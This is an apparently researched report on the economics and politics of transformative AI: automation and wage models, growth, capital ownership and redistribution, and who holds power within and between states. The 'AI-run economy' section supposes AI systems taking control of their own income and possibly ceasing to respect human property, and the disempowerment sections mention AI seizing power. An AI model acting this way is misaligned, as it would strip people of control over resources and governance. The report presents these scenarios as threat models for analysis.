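The team commissioned the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026 so it could compare the scenarios with what people expect. The survey asked when AI will match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation. Fifty-two per cent expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine per cent expect AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, while 40 per cent say it never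 will.

The researchers converted each person's answers into model values and ran the model for the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 per cent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, very close to the substantial scenario. Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, though, and the conversion is generous. Based on the eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expects AI to be able to do 71 per cent of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median of 27 per cent. The same conversion turns that 27 per cent into an m of about 0.17, which is lower than in the modest scenario.

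The model leaves out politics, catastrophic risks, financial crises and the slump in spending that mass layoffs could cause. It also leaves out robotics, which is largely why the team stops at 2030. In the extreme scenario, electricians and cleaners earn a third more because AI can't do their work, but capable robots would expose them to the same competition that office workers already face. Nor does the model include feedback from research to automation. AI enlarges the economy and therefore research budgets, but the resulting ideas never make AI better at taking over tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher by 2030.

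### Why other estimates are lower

The modest scenario's result is slightly above an estimate Daron Acemoglu published in 2025, one of the best-known low estimates. Acemoglu added up cost savings across tasks in the same way, so the dispute is about the inputs. The modest scenario's inputs give 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.007, and the extreme scenario's give 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144. The results differ by a factor of twenty, although no input differs by more than a factor of three.

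O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared published forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth. They attribute most of the gap to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. They point out that the low estimates consider only models of roughly GPT-4's generation, which dates from 2023. AI has since advanced far beyond those models, so a low value for m now looks hard to defend. This progress is a weaker reason to doubt low values for d, because adoption also depends on firms and their customers.

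### What the data show so far

The small effect on jobs so far could mean that the economy is on the modest path or at the start of a steeper one. In the model, the three paths barely differ before the end of 2027, so national totals don't yet show which one the economy is on.

AI's effect on the labour share is hard to isolate because the share was already falling. In the United States it dropped by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites more direct evidence from Minniti and colleagues, who found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. But the paper also describes AI's economic impact so far as disappointing outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing, and suggests that firms need time to reorganise. Between 1947 and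 1987, new tasks for people roughly kept pace with those that machines took over, but between 1987 and 2017 they replaced only about half. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

Studies of young workers conflict, as the American and Danish results reviewed by Karger and colleagues showed. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín titled their 2025 paper *AI is already eroding wages*, but Korinek and colleagues judge the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations to be mixed. Their own model can't separate the effects on junior workers because it assumes that everyone in cognitive work earns the same wage, from new graduates to senior partners. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer junior workers, averages across all workers could hide serious harm to the young.

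Age may not be the best guide to who is vulnerable. Manning and Aguirre studied how well American workers could adapt to losing their jobs, in work summarised by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Many of the most exposed workers are well placed to find other work, but about 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to do so.

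### Past 2030: does human work run out?

Over several decades, the main question is whether machines learn to do every task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs for each one. As computing improves, an automation frontier moves up the ranking, and Φ (phi) is the fraction of tasks it has passed.

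In the unbounded case, there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do, so people never run out of work. In the bounded case, there is a limit to how complex a task a human brain can do, and Φ equals 1 once machines pass that limit. A worker then earns only what a machine would cost for the same work, however much the economy grows, as in Korinek's equation.

Wages can collapse before that. Labour stays scarce only while

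K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker. If there are ten units of capital per worker, people lose their advantage when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, about 91 per cent. Korinek and Suh work through this case with σ at 0.2. Wages climb faster and faster until Φ reaches about 0.80, and from about 0.83 they fall by some 85 per cent. An economist who had watched the first four fifths of automation would have had every reason to predict that wages would keep rising.

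Capital accumulation, by contrast, pushes wages up, because more machines per worker make workers relatively scarce. With the paper's settings, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages eventually grow at twice the rate of automation, so automating 1 per cent of those tasks a year raises wages by 2 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, faster automation slows wage growth. At 15 per cent, wages grow by 6 per cent a year. Above 18 per cent, automation outpaces capital growth, and wages fall to what machines earn and stay there.

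Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages roughly keep up.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. Growth settles at 18 per cent a year.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation with a long tail.** Wages collapse early, then recover from about the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make people scarce again.

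The 18 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the value chosen for A, the output that a unit of capital produces each year once machines can do everything. The formula is (A − 0.14)/2, which gives 18 per cent when A is 0.5, as the paper assumes, but 8 per cent when A is 0.3. The collapse in wages in the bounded case is more robust, because it happens however much people save.

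A society could also decide to reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output. The Protected work future, in which most adults still live on wages after AGI, therefore has some support from economic models, but it becomes more expensive to maintain every year.

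### Explosive growth and what might stop it

Steady growth of 18 per cent would already be without precedent, and some economists think growth could keep accelerating. The argument is that if AI does research, a larger economy builds more AI, which produces more ideas, which enlarge the economy again. Korinek and Suh write the yearly addition to technology as

A^θ × K_A^Γ × L_A^(1−Γ)

where K_A and L_A are the capital and labour in research, and Γ (gamma) is the fraction of research tasks that machines can do. The exponent θ (theta) is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder to find. In this setup growth explodes once

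Γ > (1 − Φ)(1 − θ)

Korinek and colleagues use an estimate by Bloom and others that implies 1 − θ is about 3.1. If machines can do 90 per cent of production tasks, the explosion requires automating only 31 per cent of research tasks. If they can do only two thirds of production tasks, even fully automated research isn't enough, because 3.1 times the remaining third is more than 1.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; published version 2026), a review of growth models, finds that automating production so that machines can build more machines would be enough to greatly raise growth and lower the labour share. Automating research would speed this up but might not cause it alone. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are to production.

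Taken literally, the explosion means infinite output within a finite time, which is impossible. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year. They assume that energy and other equipment keep up, but list possible obstacles, including power grids, cooling and the limits to making chips smaller.

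The case against an explosion depends on σ. Korinek and Suh set it to 1 in their research model to keep the algebra manageable, so tasks that only people can do never cap research output. With σ below 1, every such task does cap it, however much computing goes to the others. Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argues that such tasks are easy to find: physical experiments take time, regulators have to approve the results, and people have to adopt them. AI that is adequate at nearly every step of research would therefore matter more than AI that is brilliant at a few.

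These bottlenecks are strong evidence against an explosion in the next few years. They are weaker evidence over decades, since robots could run experiments and governments could change how they approve drugs. The value of σ for research is an unsettled empirical question, so a long-run analysis should include runs with σ above and below 1.

Land, minerals and energy would stay scarce even if all work were automated. Chips and the factories that make them are also scarce now, but companies can build more, so Korinek and Suh expect compute eventually to earn no more than other capital. When they add a fixed resource that receives 10 per cent of income to their business-as-usual case, wages peak after about ten years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. The resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation outpaces capital accumulation even though human tasks never run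 out. Natural resources have long received less than 5 per cent of income, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues take from Trammell and Patel. A smaller share would presumably delay the result, but in the model it would not prevent it.

Bottlenecks don't guarantee workers a large share of income either. Agrawal and colleagues report a result by Restrepo in which people keep some economic role after AGI, but wages settle near the cost of the computing that could replace workers, and the labour share approaches zero.

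### Who owns the capital

These growth models don't show who gets rich. Korinek and Suh's economy has a single household that represents everyone and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, the household lives on its dividends. Real ownership is far more concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and shares in public companies more than 0.9.

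Growiec and colleagues track ownership by writing a country's disposable income as

(1 − τ_K)(1 − ζ_K) r K + (1 − τ_H) w H + (1 − τ_AI)(1 − ζ_AI) p AI + T

The first term is income from physical capital K, which includes chips and robots. The second is pay for human work H, and the third is income from AI software, which sells at price p. Each τ (tau) is a tax rate. Each ζ (zeta) is the fraction of the capital or software that foreigners own, and T is an equal payment to everyone.

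If some essential tasks stay human, people keep a substantial share of income in the long run. Once machines can do all of them, capital's share approaches 1, and the shares of human work and AI software both approach zero. Growiec and colleagues reason that software's share falls because owners can copy it onto any available chip for almost nothing, so after an initial boom chips and robots become the scarce part. This result requires competition, but their framework leaves market power open. Athey and Morton, in another study that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, expect AI's high fixed costs and data advantages to favour a few firms. A lasting monopoly could keep charging for its models even when copying them costs almost nothing.

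When capital's share of income is near 1, who receives income depends almost entirely on who owns capital. Growiec and colleagues assume that large and small fortunes grow at the same rate, so inequality rises in their analysis only because capital takes more of the total. Differences in saving would increase it further. Suppose capital earns 8.3 per cent a year after depreciation for twenty years, as in the extreme scenario, and one family starts with 1 million dollars and another with 10,000. If both reinvest half their returns, both fortunes grow about 2.3 times, and the ratio stays at 100 to 1. If the rich family reinvests nine tenths of its returns and the other has to spend all of its returns on living costs, the ratio reaches about 420 to 1. The second case is more realistic when wages no longer cover living costs.

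### Sharing the gains

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues call it neutral by itself, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the gaps between people unchanged. The gaps do stay the same in dollars, but they shrink in proportion. If two people have incomes of $10 and $90, giving each another $50 reduces the ratio between them from 9:1 to about 2.3:1. Someone has to pay for the basic income, and most of the comparison concerns how.

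| Policy | Who owns the capital | Effect on income gaps after full automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital: everyone holds a stake | Many people | Large | Fails if people can sell or accumulate stakes |
| Capital tax, paid out as basic income | As before | Large | Owners can move capital abroad or hide it |
| Permits to build compute and robots, revenue paid out | As before | Large | Needs close monitoring |
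| Land or energy tax, paid out | As before | Smaller | These resources earn little today |
| Consumption tax, paid out | As before | Smaller | Misses resources that AI systems use for themselves |
| Tax on the use of AI models, paid out | As before | None in the long run | Software's share of income shrinks |

If all income came from capital, a 30 per cent tax on that income, shared out equally, would shrink every income gap by 30 per cent. A 100 per cent tax would give everyone the same income, as would perfectly equal ownership. Growiec and colleagues still expect the tax to work less well than basic capital, because the original owners keep their capital, so they have a reason to evade the tax and lobby against it. Basic capital also grows automatically with the economy, whereas a government has to keep raising a basic income.

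The order in which a government uses these tools matters too. A tax on the use of AI models could raise useful revenue early, while software's share of income is high, and Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes for the transition because they don't discourage investment. A government that relied on either permanently would lose its tax base. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, the ζ terms come first, since it can't easily tax or share out capital that foreigners own abroad.

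### An AI-run economy beside a human one

In the income formula, ζ could also stand for capital that no human owns. Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems manage the income from their own services, either because competitive pressure leads companies to let them make the decisions or because the systems take control. The AI systems then buy chips and robots and reinvest the proceeds. They respect human property, so two economies grow side by side.

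Suppose the AI-run part of the economy starts at 1 per cent of world GDP and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the human part grows by 2 per cent. The two are equal after about 28 years. Fourteen years later, the AI-run part is more than 90 per cent of the total. World GDP would grow faster and faster, while people's incomes rose at an ordinary pace. Inequality among humans might even fall after an initial rise, since the largest fortunes would be growing in the AI-run part rather than among people.

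Growiec and colleagues doubt that such an arrangement would be stable on a finite planet. The two economies would need the same land, energy and minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI might stop respecting human property. If it did, it would decide how much income people received, if any, and no tax or shareholding scheme would make a difference.

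## Working out who holds power inside a country

Any scheme for sharing the gains from AI needs a government that wants to adopt it and will maintain it after the owners of capital grow richer. Predicting what governments will want requires looking at two time scales. Over several decades, automation may weaken governments' reasons for looking after ordinary people. Over the next ten years, most of those reasons remain, and more depends on which companies, agencies and voters get to write the rules for AI.

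### Labour, taxes and force

Elections are the most visible way to influence a government, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states also serve their citizens because they can't function without them.

A state that wants a productive economy depends on people's work, so it has to educate them and give them some security. They can also strike if it treats them badly. Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations.

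People pay most of the taxes, largely without being forced to. A government that depends on taxes from wages loses money when its people are ill, poorly educated or hostile. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, the government would have more reason to look after the companies.

Finally, people staff the army, the police and the civil service. They can refuse an order, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Even a totalitarian regime has to avoid angering the part of the population its security forces come from.

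These sources of leverage may weaken at different speeds. Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, workers still receive 45 per cent of income, so governments will depend on their work and taxes for some time. Their dependence on police and soldiers could end sooner. These are a small part of the workforce, and a ruler may buy machines to replace them even if no company would find such machines profitable.

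### When a revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), wanted to explain why a ruling elite would ever give other people the vote. Their model has a rich elite, which makes up a fraction δ of the population and receives a fraction θ of all income, and poorer citizens, who share the rest. If average income is ȳ and the elite redistributes nothing, each citizen receives

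(1 − θ)ȳ / (1 − δ)

In the model a revolt always succeeds. The citizens take everything the elite had, but the fighting permanently destroys a fraction μ of the economy, so each citizen then receives

(1 − μ)ȳ / (1 − δ)

The second amount is larger whenever θ > μ, so a revolt is profitable when the elite's share of income exceeds the share that a revolt would destroy.

Suppose total income is 100, and compare a country before and after its rulers automate their security forces:

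| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elite's share of income (θ) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Share a revolt would destroy (μ) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Citizens' total income without a revolt | 50 | 45 |
| Citizens' total income after a revolt | 70 | 40 |
| Does a revolt pay? | Yes | No |

Inequality has grown, but the threat of revolt has gone, so the elite no longer has that reason to make concessions. μ can rise even if a revolt would not destroy more of the economy, because Acemoglu and Robinson also use it loosely for how hard a revolt is to organise, and surveillance makes organising harder.

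The result depends on automating security before most other work. If machines later did nearly everything, the elite's share might reach 0.95. With μ still at 0.6, citizens would have 5 without a revolt and 40 after one, so the threat of revolt would return. Automation therefore removes the threat only if it raises μ faster than θ, or raises μ almost to 1. Owners who could disable their data centres remotely might raise μ that far, since citizens would then gain very little from a successful revolt.

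The model treats the citizens as one player, but a revolt is a collective action problem, since anyone who stays at home avoids the risk of prison and still shares the benefits. Revolutionary movements have addressed this with ideology and with rewards for those who join. The Viet Minh in Vietnam gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the Communists favoured collective farms. The Viet Minh also split the revolution into small local tasks with quick results. Facial recognition makes it easier to identify participants, so a movement would have to offer larger rewards or inspire stronger beliefs.

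### Promises, votes and repression

An elite facing a revolt that would leave the rebels better off can offer to share its income. But people can rarely stay mobilised for long, and once they go home the elite has no reason to keep sharing.

The general version of this calculation comes from Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures at MIT. To put numbers on it, take the "before" country, and suppose that citizens can organise in any given year with probability q, that money next year counts for 95 per cent as much as money now, and that the elite pays them T in the years when they are organised and nothing otherwise. Counting from a year of unrest, the promise is worth the same to the citizens as a steady income of

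50 + (0.05 + 0.95q) × T

If the elite is a tenth of the population, the most it can offer is complete equality, which would give the citizens 90 out of 100, so T is 40 (ignoring any cost of collecting taxes). If the citizens can organise in one year out of five (q = 0.2), the promise is worth 50 + 0.24 × 40 = 59.6, while a revolt is worth 70. The citizens would reject even a promise of complete equality in every dangerous year, because most years would not be dangerous. They would accept only if q were above about 0.47.

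Acemoglu and Robinson see democratisation as a way of turning the majority's temporary advantage into a lasting one. The majority can win concessions by threatening revolt, but the elite can withdraw them once the threat passes. Giving the majority the vote solves this problem, because the majority then sets taxes even when revolt is unlikely.

The elite can also repress. Even if repression used up everything the elite earned in dangerous years, it would cost 0.24 × 50 = 12 a year by the same calculation, whereas a lasting concession large enough to prevent a revolt would cost at least 20. An elite that can repress will therefore do so unless unrest becomes much more frequent. More generally, the lectures find that democracy emerges at intermediate levels of inequality. When inequality is low, revolt doesn't pay, and when it is very high, the elite would lose so much under majority rule that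 it prefers repression. AI could make repression more likely by raising inequality and making repression cheaper.

A similar logic applies to coups in existing democracies. An elite that loses from majority rule has a motive to end it, and voters can't credibly promise to keep taxes low once the danger of a coup has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to be less secure where inequality is greater and where the elite's wealth is easy to tax, as land is. A finished data centre is hard to hide or move, so its owners might fear voters much as landowners did, though they can build the next one abroad.

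Most countries that became democratic in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America did so amid unrest, which fits the model. Aidt and Jensen tested it on extensions of the vote in Europe, using upheavals in neighbouring countries to separate cause from effect. Acemoglu describes the evidence as partly consistent with the theory, with much work left to do. Fearon and Francois (2021) offer a rival explanation, modelling transitions led by those already in power. They find these more likely when a ruler expects benefits from abroad, provided the old and new groups can share power afterwards. Galor and Moav suggest instead that elites extended the vote as part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. Automation would remove that motive, but pressure from other countries could remain.

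### Oil-rich states as a test

Some governments collect little tax from their people and live instead on the rent from oil or another resource. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an existing example of what AI revenue might do. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its revenue to keep the army and the wealthy loyal.

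Statistical studies give this partial support. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they grew more dependent on resources. Their objection is serious because the Gulf monarchies were monarchies before anyone found oil there, so comparing them with Europe can wrongly attribute to oil a form of government that predates it. Ross later argued that the harm dates mainly from the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and began to receive most of the money.

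Norway is the best-known exception. It had been under parliamentary government for 85 years when it discovered its first large oilfield in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, saves much of the revenue in a public fund, and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. So a state can receive huge sums that don't come from wages and still answer to voters, at least if the voters were in charge first. But most Norwegian adults still work, pay tax on their wages and could be called up to defend the country. AI might weaken all of these sources of leverage, whereas oil weakened only one.

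The United Arab Emirates and Qatar may be closer to an automated economy. Foreigners without political rights do most of the work there, and citizens live well on income the state distributes but have little say in how they are governed. But these states still need people, and the foreign workers can go home.

### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It examines whether AI helps an autocratic government keep control, and whether the government's purchases help the AI industry in return. Its data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

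Local police and security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras. Places with unrest might differ from others in many ways, so a further analysis used the weather, which affects whether people protest, and got similar results.

Beraja and colleagues again used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings people into the streets led to less unrest in places that had already built up more AI for public security. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes made no such difference, which suggests that the surveillance was responsible. However, the unrest data come from news reports, so a city that bought cameras and also censored the news more tightly would look calmer than it was.

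Agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is an early sign that the third source of leverage is weakening, since the state needs fewer people who could refuse to disperse a crowd.

The AI industry also gained. Within two years of a first contract from a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, including products for ordinary commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Control of the population and progress in AI therefore reinforced each other, although economists have usually expected autocracy to hold innovation back.

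Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Their study also examines protest but not public spending, so it doesn't test the revolt model's prediction that local governments would spend less on schools or hospitals once they felt safer.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues combine these mechanisms in their account of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through a long series of reasonable decisions. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are good and cheap. The state comes to depend on AI for revenue, administration and security, so it has less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Nobody has to intend this, and the AI systems don't have to seek power, whereas many accounts of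 AI risk feature a system that seizes power suddenly.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than now, with less crime and better public services, but elections stop affecting important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper argues that people couldn't easily stop the process because each protection depends on the others. For example, voters might use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on influencing both the state and public opinion.

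In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson replies that people who own capital will still receive income when wages disappear, and can have AI invest it for them. A government could also tax any income that AI systems earned. Presidents and company directors would keep their formal powers and are few enough to coordinate. If AI is aligned (meaning it does what its users intend), they would also have honest advisers to warn them of what was coming. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group, which he guesses is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite aligned AI. The two sides largely agree that people outside the small group have poor prospects.

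Ownership and law might protect the majority, as they protect pensioners, who keep their savings and votes after they stop working. But pensioners have allies with leverage, because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Without such allies, people can rely on their property only as far as the state is willing to enforce their rights to it. A broad distribution of shares, such as the universal basic capital that Growiec and colleagues favour, would have to survive in a country where the shareholders had no other way to press their case.

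Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but Acemoglu points out that repression and low-wage labour continued. Landowners had enough informal power to cancel out the formal right. The right stayed in the Constitution, though, and civil rights campaigners could demand its enforcement in the 1960s. Rulers can also keep a formal power after losing control over how it is used. Britain's monarch still appoints the prime minister but has little say in the choice. The monarchy lost that control through a civil war and a deposition, so this is weak evidence that rulers lose power without noticing.

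In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects as a sociologist that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain feedback that makes things worse and almost none that makes them better. Society slides towards disaster without strikes, new parties or serious conflict, which would be historically odd. Jedlička expects the largest disruptions to come partly from people's anticipation of advanced AI, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The criticism is a little harsh, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why they think it could fail. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, which is a real gap.

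The revolt model suggests that who holds power depends largely on when people resist. Resistance is most likely to work while people can still strike, withhold taxes and refuse orders. They may keep some power afterwards if they use that period to obtain rights that are hard to reverse, such as a constitutional right to a share of capital income or a legal requirement that people command the police. If they wait until the effects are obvious, they may have less to bargain with. Davidson, by contrast, thinks most work on a gradual process can wait because the process will be easier to understand and fix as it unfolds. Waiting is reasonable for problems that leave people's leverage intact, but automating the security forces would weaken that leverage.

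### Mapping the actors who write AI rules

For scenarios set in the next decade, an analyst can work with the interests that exist now. The analysis should start from one specific rule, because the same company may support a reporting requirement but oppose a licensing requirement. The analyst then lists who would gain or lose from the rule, what each of them controls, and where each could block or delay it.

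| Actor | What it mainly wants | What it controls | Where it can block or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Freedom to train and sell models; rules that burden rivals more | Models, technical knowledge, money for lobbying | Legislatures, courts, access to information |
| Chip and cloud firms | More customers, sites and electricity | Compute and where to build it | Investment decisions, trade rules |
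| Workers | Pay and secure jobs | Their labour | Strikes, contracts, workplaces with no substitute |
| Voters | Low bills, safety, a share of the gains | Votes and local opinion | Elections, referendums, planning decisions |
| Agencies | Authority, budgets, no scandals | Permits, inspections, fines | Slow approvals, weak or strict enforcement |
| The military | An advantage over rivals and reliable suppliers | Large contracts and secrecy | Exemptions on grounds of national security |

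The rows are simplifications, and an analyst should split any row that groups actors with conflicting interests. For instance, a chip firm wants to sell to every developer, while each developer would prefer its rivals to run short of chips. The country considering a limit on training would benefit from mapping American politics as carefully as its own, because American legislators and courts could undo a limit it had spent years negotiating.

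A group's size is a weaker guide to its power than one might expect. Leicht predicts that AI will meet stronger resistance than port automation did, because the threatened office workers are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers. That may be right about elections, but in a strike dockworkers have the advantage of belonging to one union and controlling a place goods must pass through. Office workers are more likely to get results by voting, because they are scattered across thousands of employers and the AI that threatens their jobs could also do their work during a strike.

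A map of who holds power also needs a date, because power can shift. Leicht warns that American AI companies have tied themselves closely to one political party, which leaves them vulnerable whenever the other returns to office. A serious accident could change public opinion even faster. The analyst can redraw the map for each event and check whether the rule would still pass.

### Concentrated benefits, diffuse costs and capture

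Suppose a rule would transfer 1 billion dollars from 330 million people to five companies. Each company would gain 200 million dollars, and each person would lose about 3 dollars. Lobbying that raises the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points is worth up to 10 million dollars to each company, but hardly anyone would spend an evening fighting the rule to save 3 dollars. Such a rule can pass even if it costs the public more in total than the companies gain.

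Capture happens when a legislature or agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Officials may depend on the industry for information or hope to work there later, so bribes are rarely necessary. AI adds another route, because an agency may come to rely on a developer's models for its daily work.

In a model from Acemoglu's lectures, based on work with Robinson, a small elite can capture a democracy so fully that it is as likely to get its way there as in a dictatorship. Each member of the elite decides how much to spend on political influence. There are too many citizens for any one of them to find such spending worthwhile, but their numbers give them some power, and democracy gives them more. The elite responds to democracy by spending exactly enough extra to cancel this added power. If that takes $100 million, each member of a five-person elite pays $20 million. The elite's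 chances improve when it has fewer members and when more money is at stake, and both conditions describe the market for the most advanced AI.

The result is extreme because the model assumes that money buys as much influence in a democracy as elsewhere. If democratic rules make influence more expensive, perhaps by limiting campaign spending, the elite gets its way less often. If the citizens' advantage is large enough, democracy can also last permanently in the model. An analyst should look at what a company's money can buy as well as how much it spends.

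### State capacity

A law has little effect if the government lacks the capacity to carry it out. State capacity requires skilled staff, information, money and the authority to punish, and it varies by task. The Chinese agencies in the study by Beraja and colleagues became better at watching citizens, but that doesn't mean they could judge whether a new AI model was safe. An AI regulator needs people who can read a developer's safety tests and spot what is missing, and developers offer those people much higher pay.

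Governments could also lose capacity as they hand more work to AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government that keeps diverting staff and money from prevention to visible crises, until it no longer has the expertise to question the AI it relies on. In the simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can formally contest AI decisions. These timings should not be used as forecasts, because the equations assume the decline and are not based on measurements of any government. The mechanism is still plausible, and Sahoo's suggested remedy, a protected budget for agencies that work on prevention, would be fairly cheap to try.

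### American AI politics in 2026

Residents of many American towns have opposed new data centres, often because they fear higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise. Many data centres need permission from a local council that those residents elect, which gives voters a way to block the projects.

People near a data centre bear much of the burden, while the benefits go to customers and shareholders elsewhere. This gives opponents a strong reason to organise, which reverses the usual pattern of interests. They can also do so easily, by voting or spending an evening at a council meeting, without hiring a lobbyist. But organised opposition appears only where someone cared enough to start it, so it doesn't show what the whole country thinks. Companies can also build in the next county or abroad.

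Such disputes show that people can have leverage that doesn't depend on their jobs. AI needs land, water and electricity, and local people have some control over all three. They could keep this leverage even if wages disappeared, unless a state or national government takes planning decisions away from towns.

State legislators have also regulated AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

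The map helps explain why such laws could pass. They cover only a few companies, so small firms have little reason to join the opposition, and publishing a framework costs far less than delaying a model. The laws are correspondingly mild. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 1 million dollars, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. A company that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model a day early would need another reason to comply, such as protecting its reputation or avoiding lawsuits.

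Much also depends on state capacity. A report filed within 72 hours helps only if someone at the agency can understand it and act on it. Independent audits could make up for a shortage of expert officials, but auditors chosen and paid by developers would have a reason to please them. Congress could also override state laws, so companies may find it cheaper to lobby Congress than every state legislature.

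A map of power that treats each developer as a single actor can also be wrong. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the shareholders, elects a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Shares that give their owners little say over an AI company could let its board put safety ahead of profit when investors object, but they would equally protect directors who made a bad decision. Broad ownership of such shares may also protect people less than hoped after their labour loses its value. The public would receive an income from AI for as long as the company paid dividends, but would have little influence over what it builds.

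The trust raises the same commitment problem as the elite's promise to the citizens, because the rules that give it power over the board can be amended. How much protection it offers depends on who must approve an amendment and whether they would still want the trust to constrain the board when a great deal of money was at stake.

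## Working out how the balance between states shifts

Whoever holds power inside a country also decides how to use its strength abroad, and AI could change how much strength it has. Growth enlarges the budget for armed forces, research and foreign aid. The United States spends a smaller share of its income on its military than Algeria does, but its economy is more than 100 times larger, as ISS African Futures' *Global Power Shifts* points out. (African Futures is a forecasting programme at the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute.)

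Compute matters because it limits how many copies of an AI system a country can run. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can put roughly ten times as many AI workers on a problem. Access to the best models matters most where a short lead is enough, for example in finding flaws in a rival's software before the rival can fix them. Futures in which one state leads, such as Pavel and colleagues' The New '90s, assume that the leading state can turn these advantages into lasting power.

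### How a growth gap compounds

Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of world output and AI raises its growth to 20 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises by a factor of 1.20/1.03 each year. A 90 per cent share means a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times the starting ratio, so the time needed is

t = ln 27 / ln(1.20/1.03) ≈ 22 years

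The answer depends heavily on how fast the others grow:

| Growth elsewhere | Leader reaches half of world output | Leader reaches 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 7 years | 22 years |
| 10% a year | 13 years | 38 years |
| 15% a year | 26 years | 77 years |

These growth rates are assumptions, though 20 per cent is close to the 18 per cent at which Korinek and Suh's AGI economy settles.

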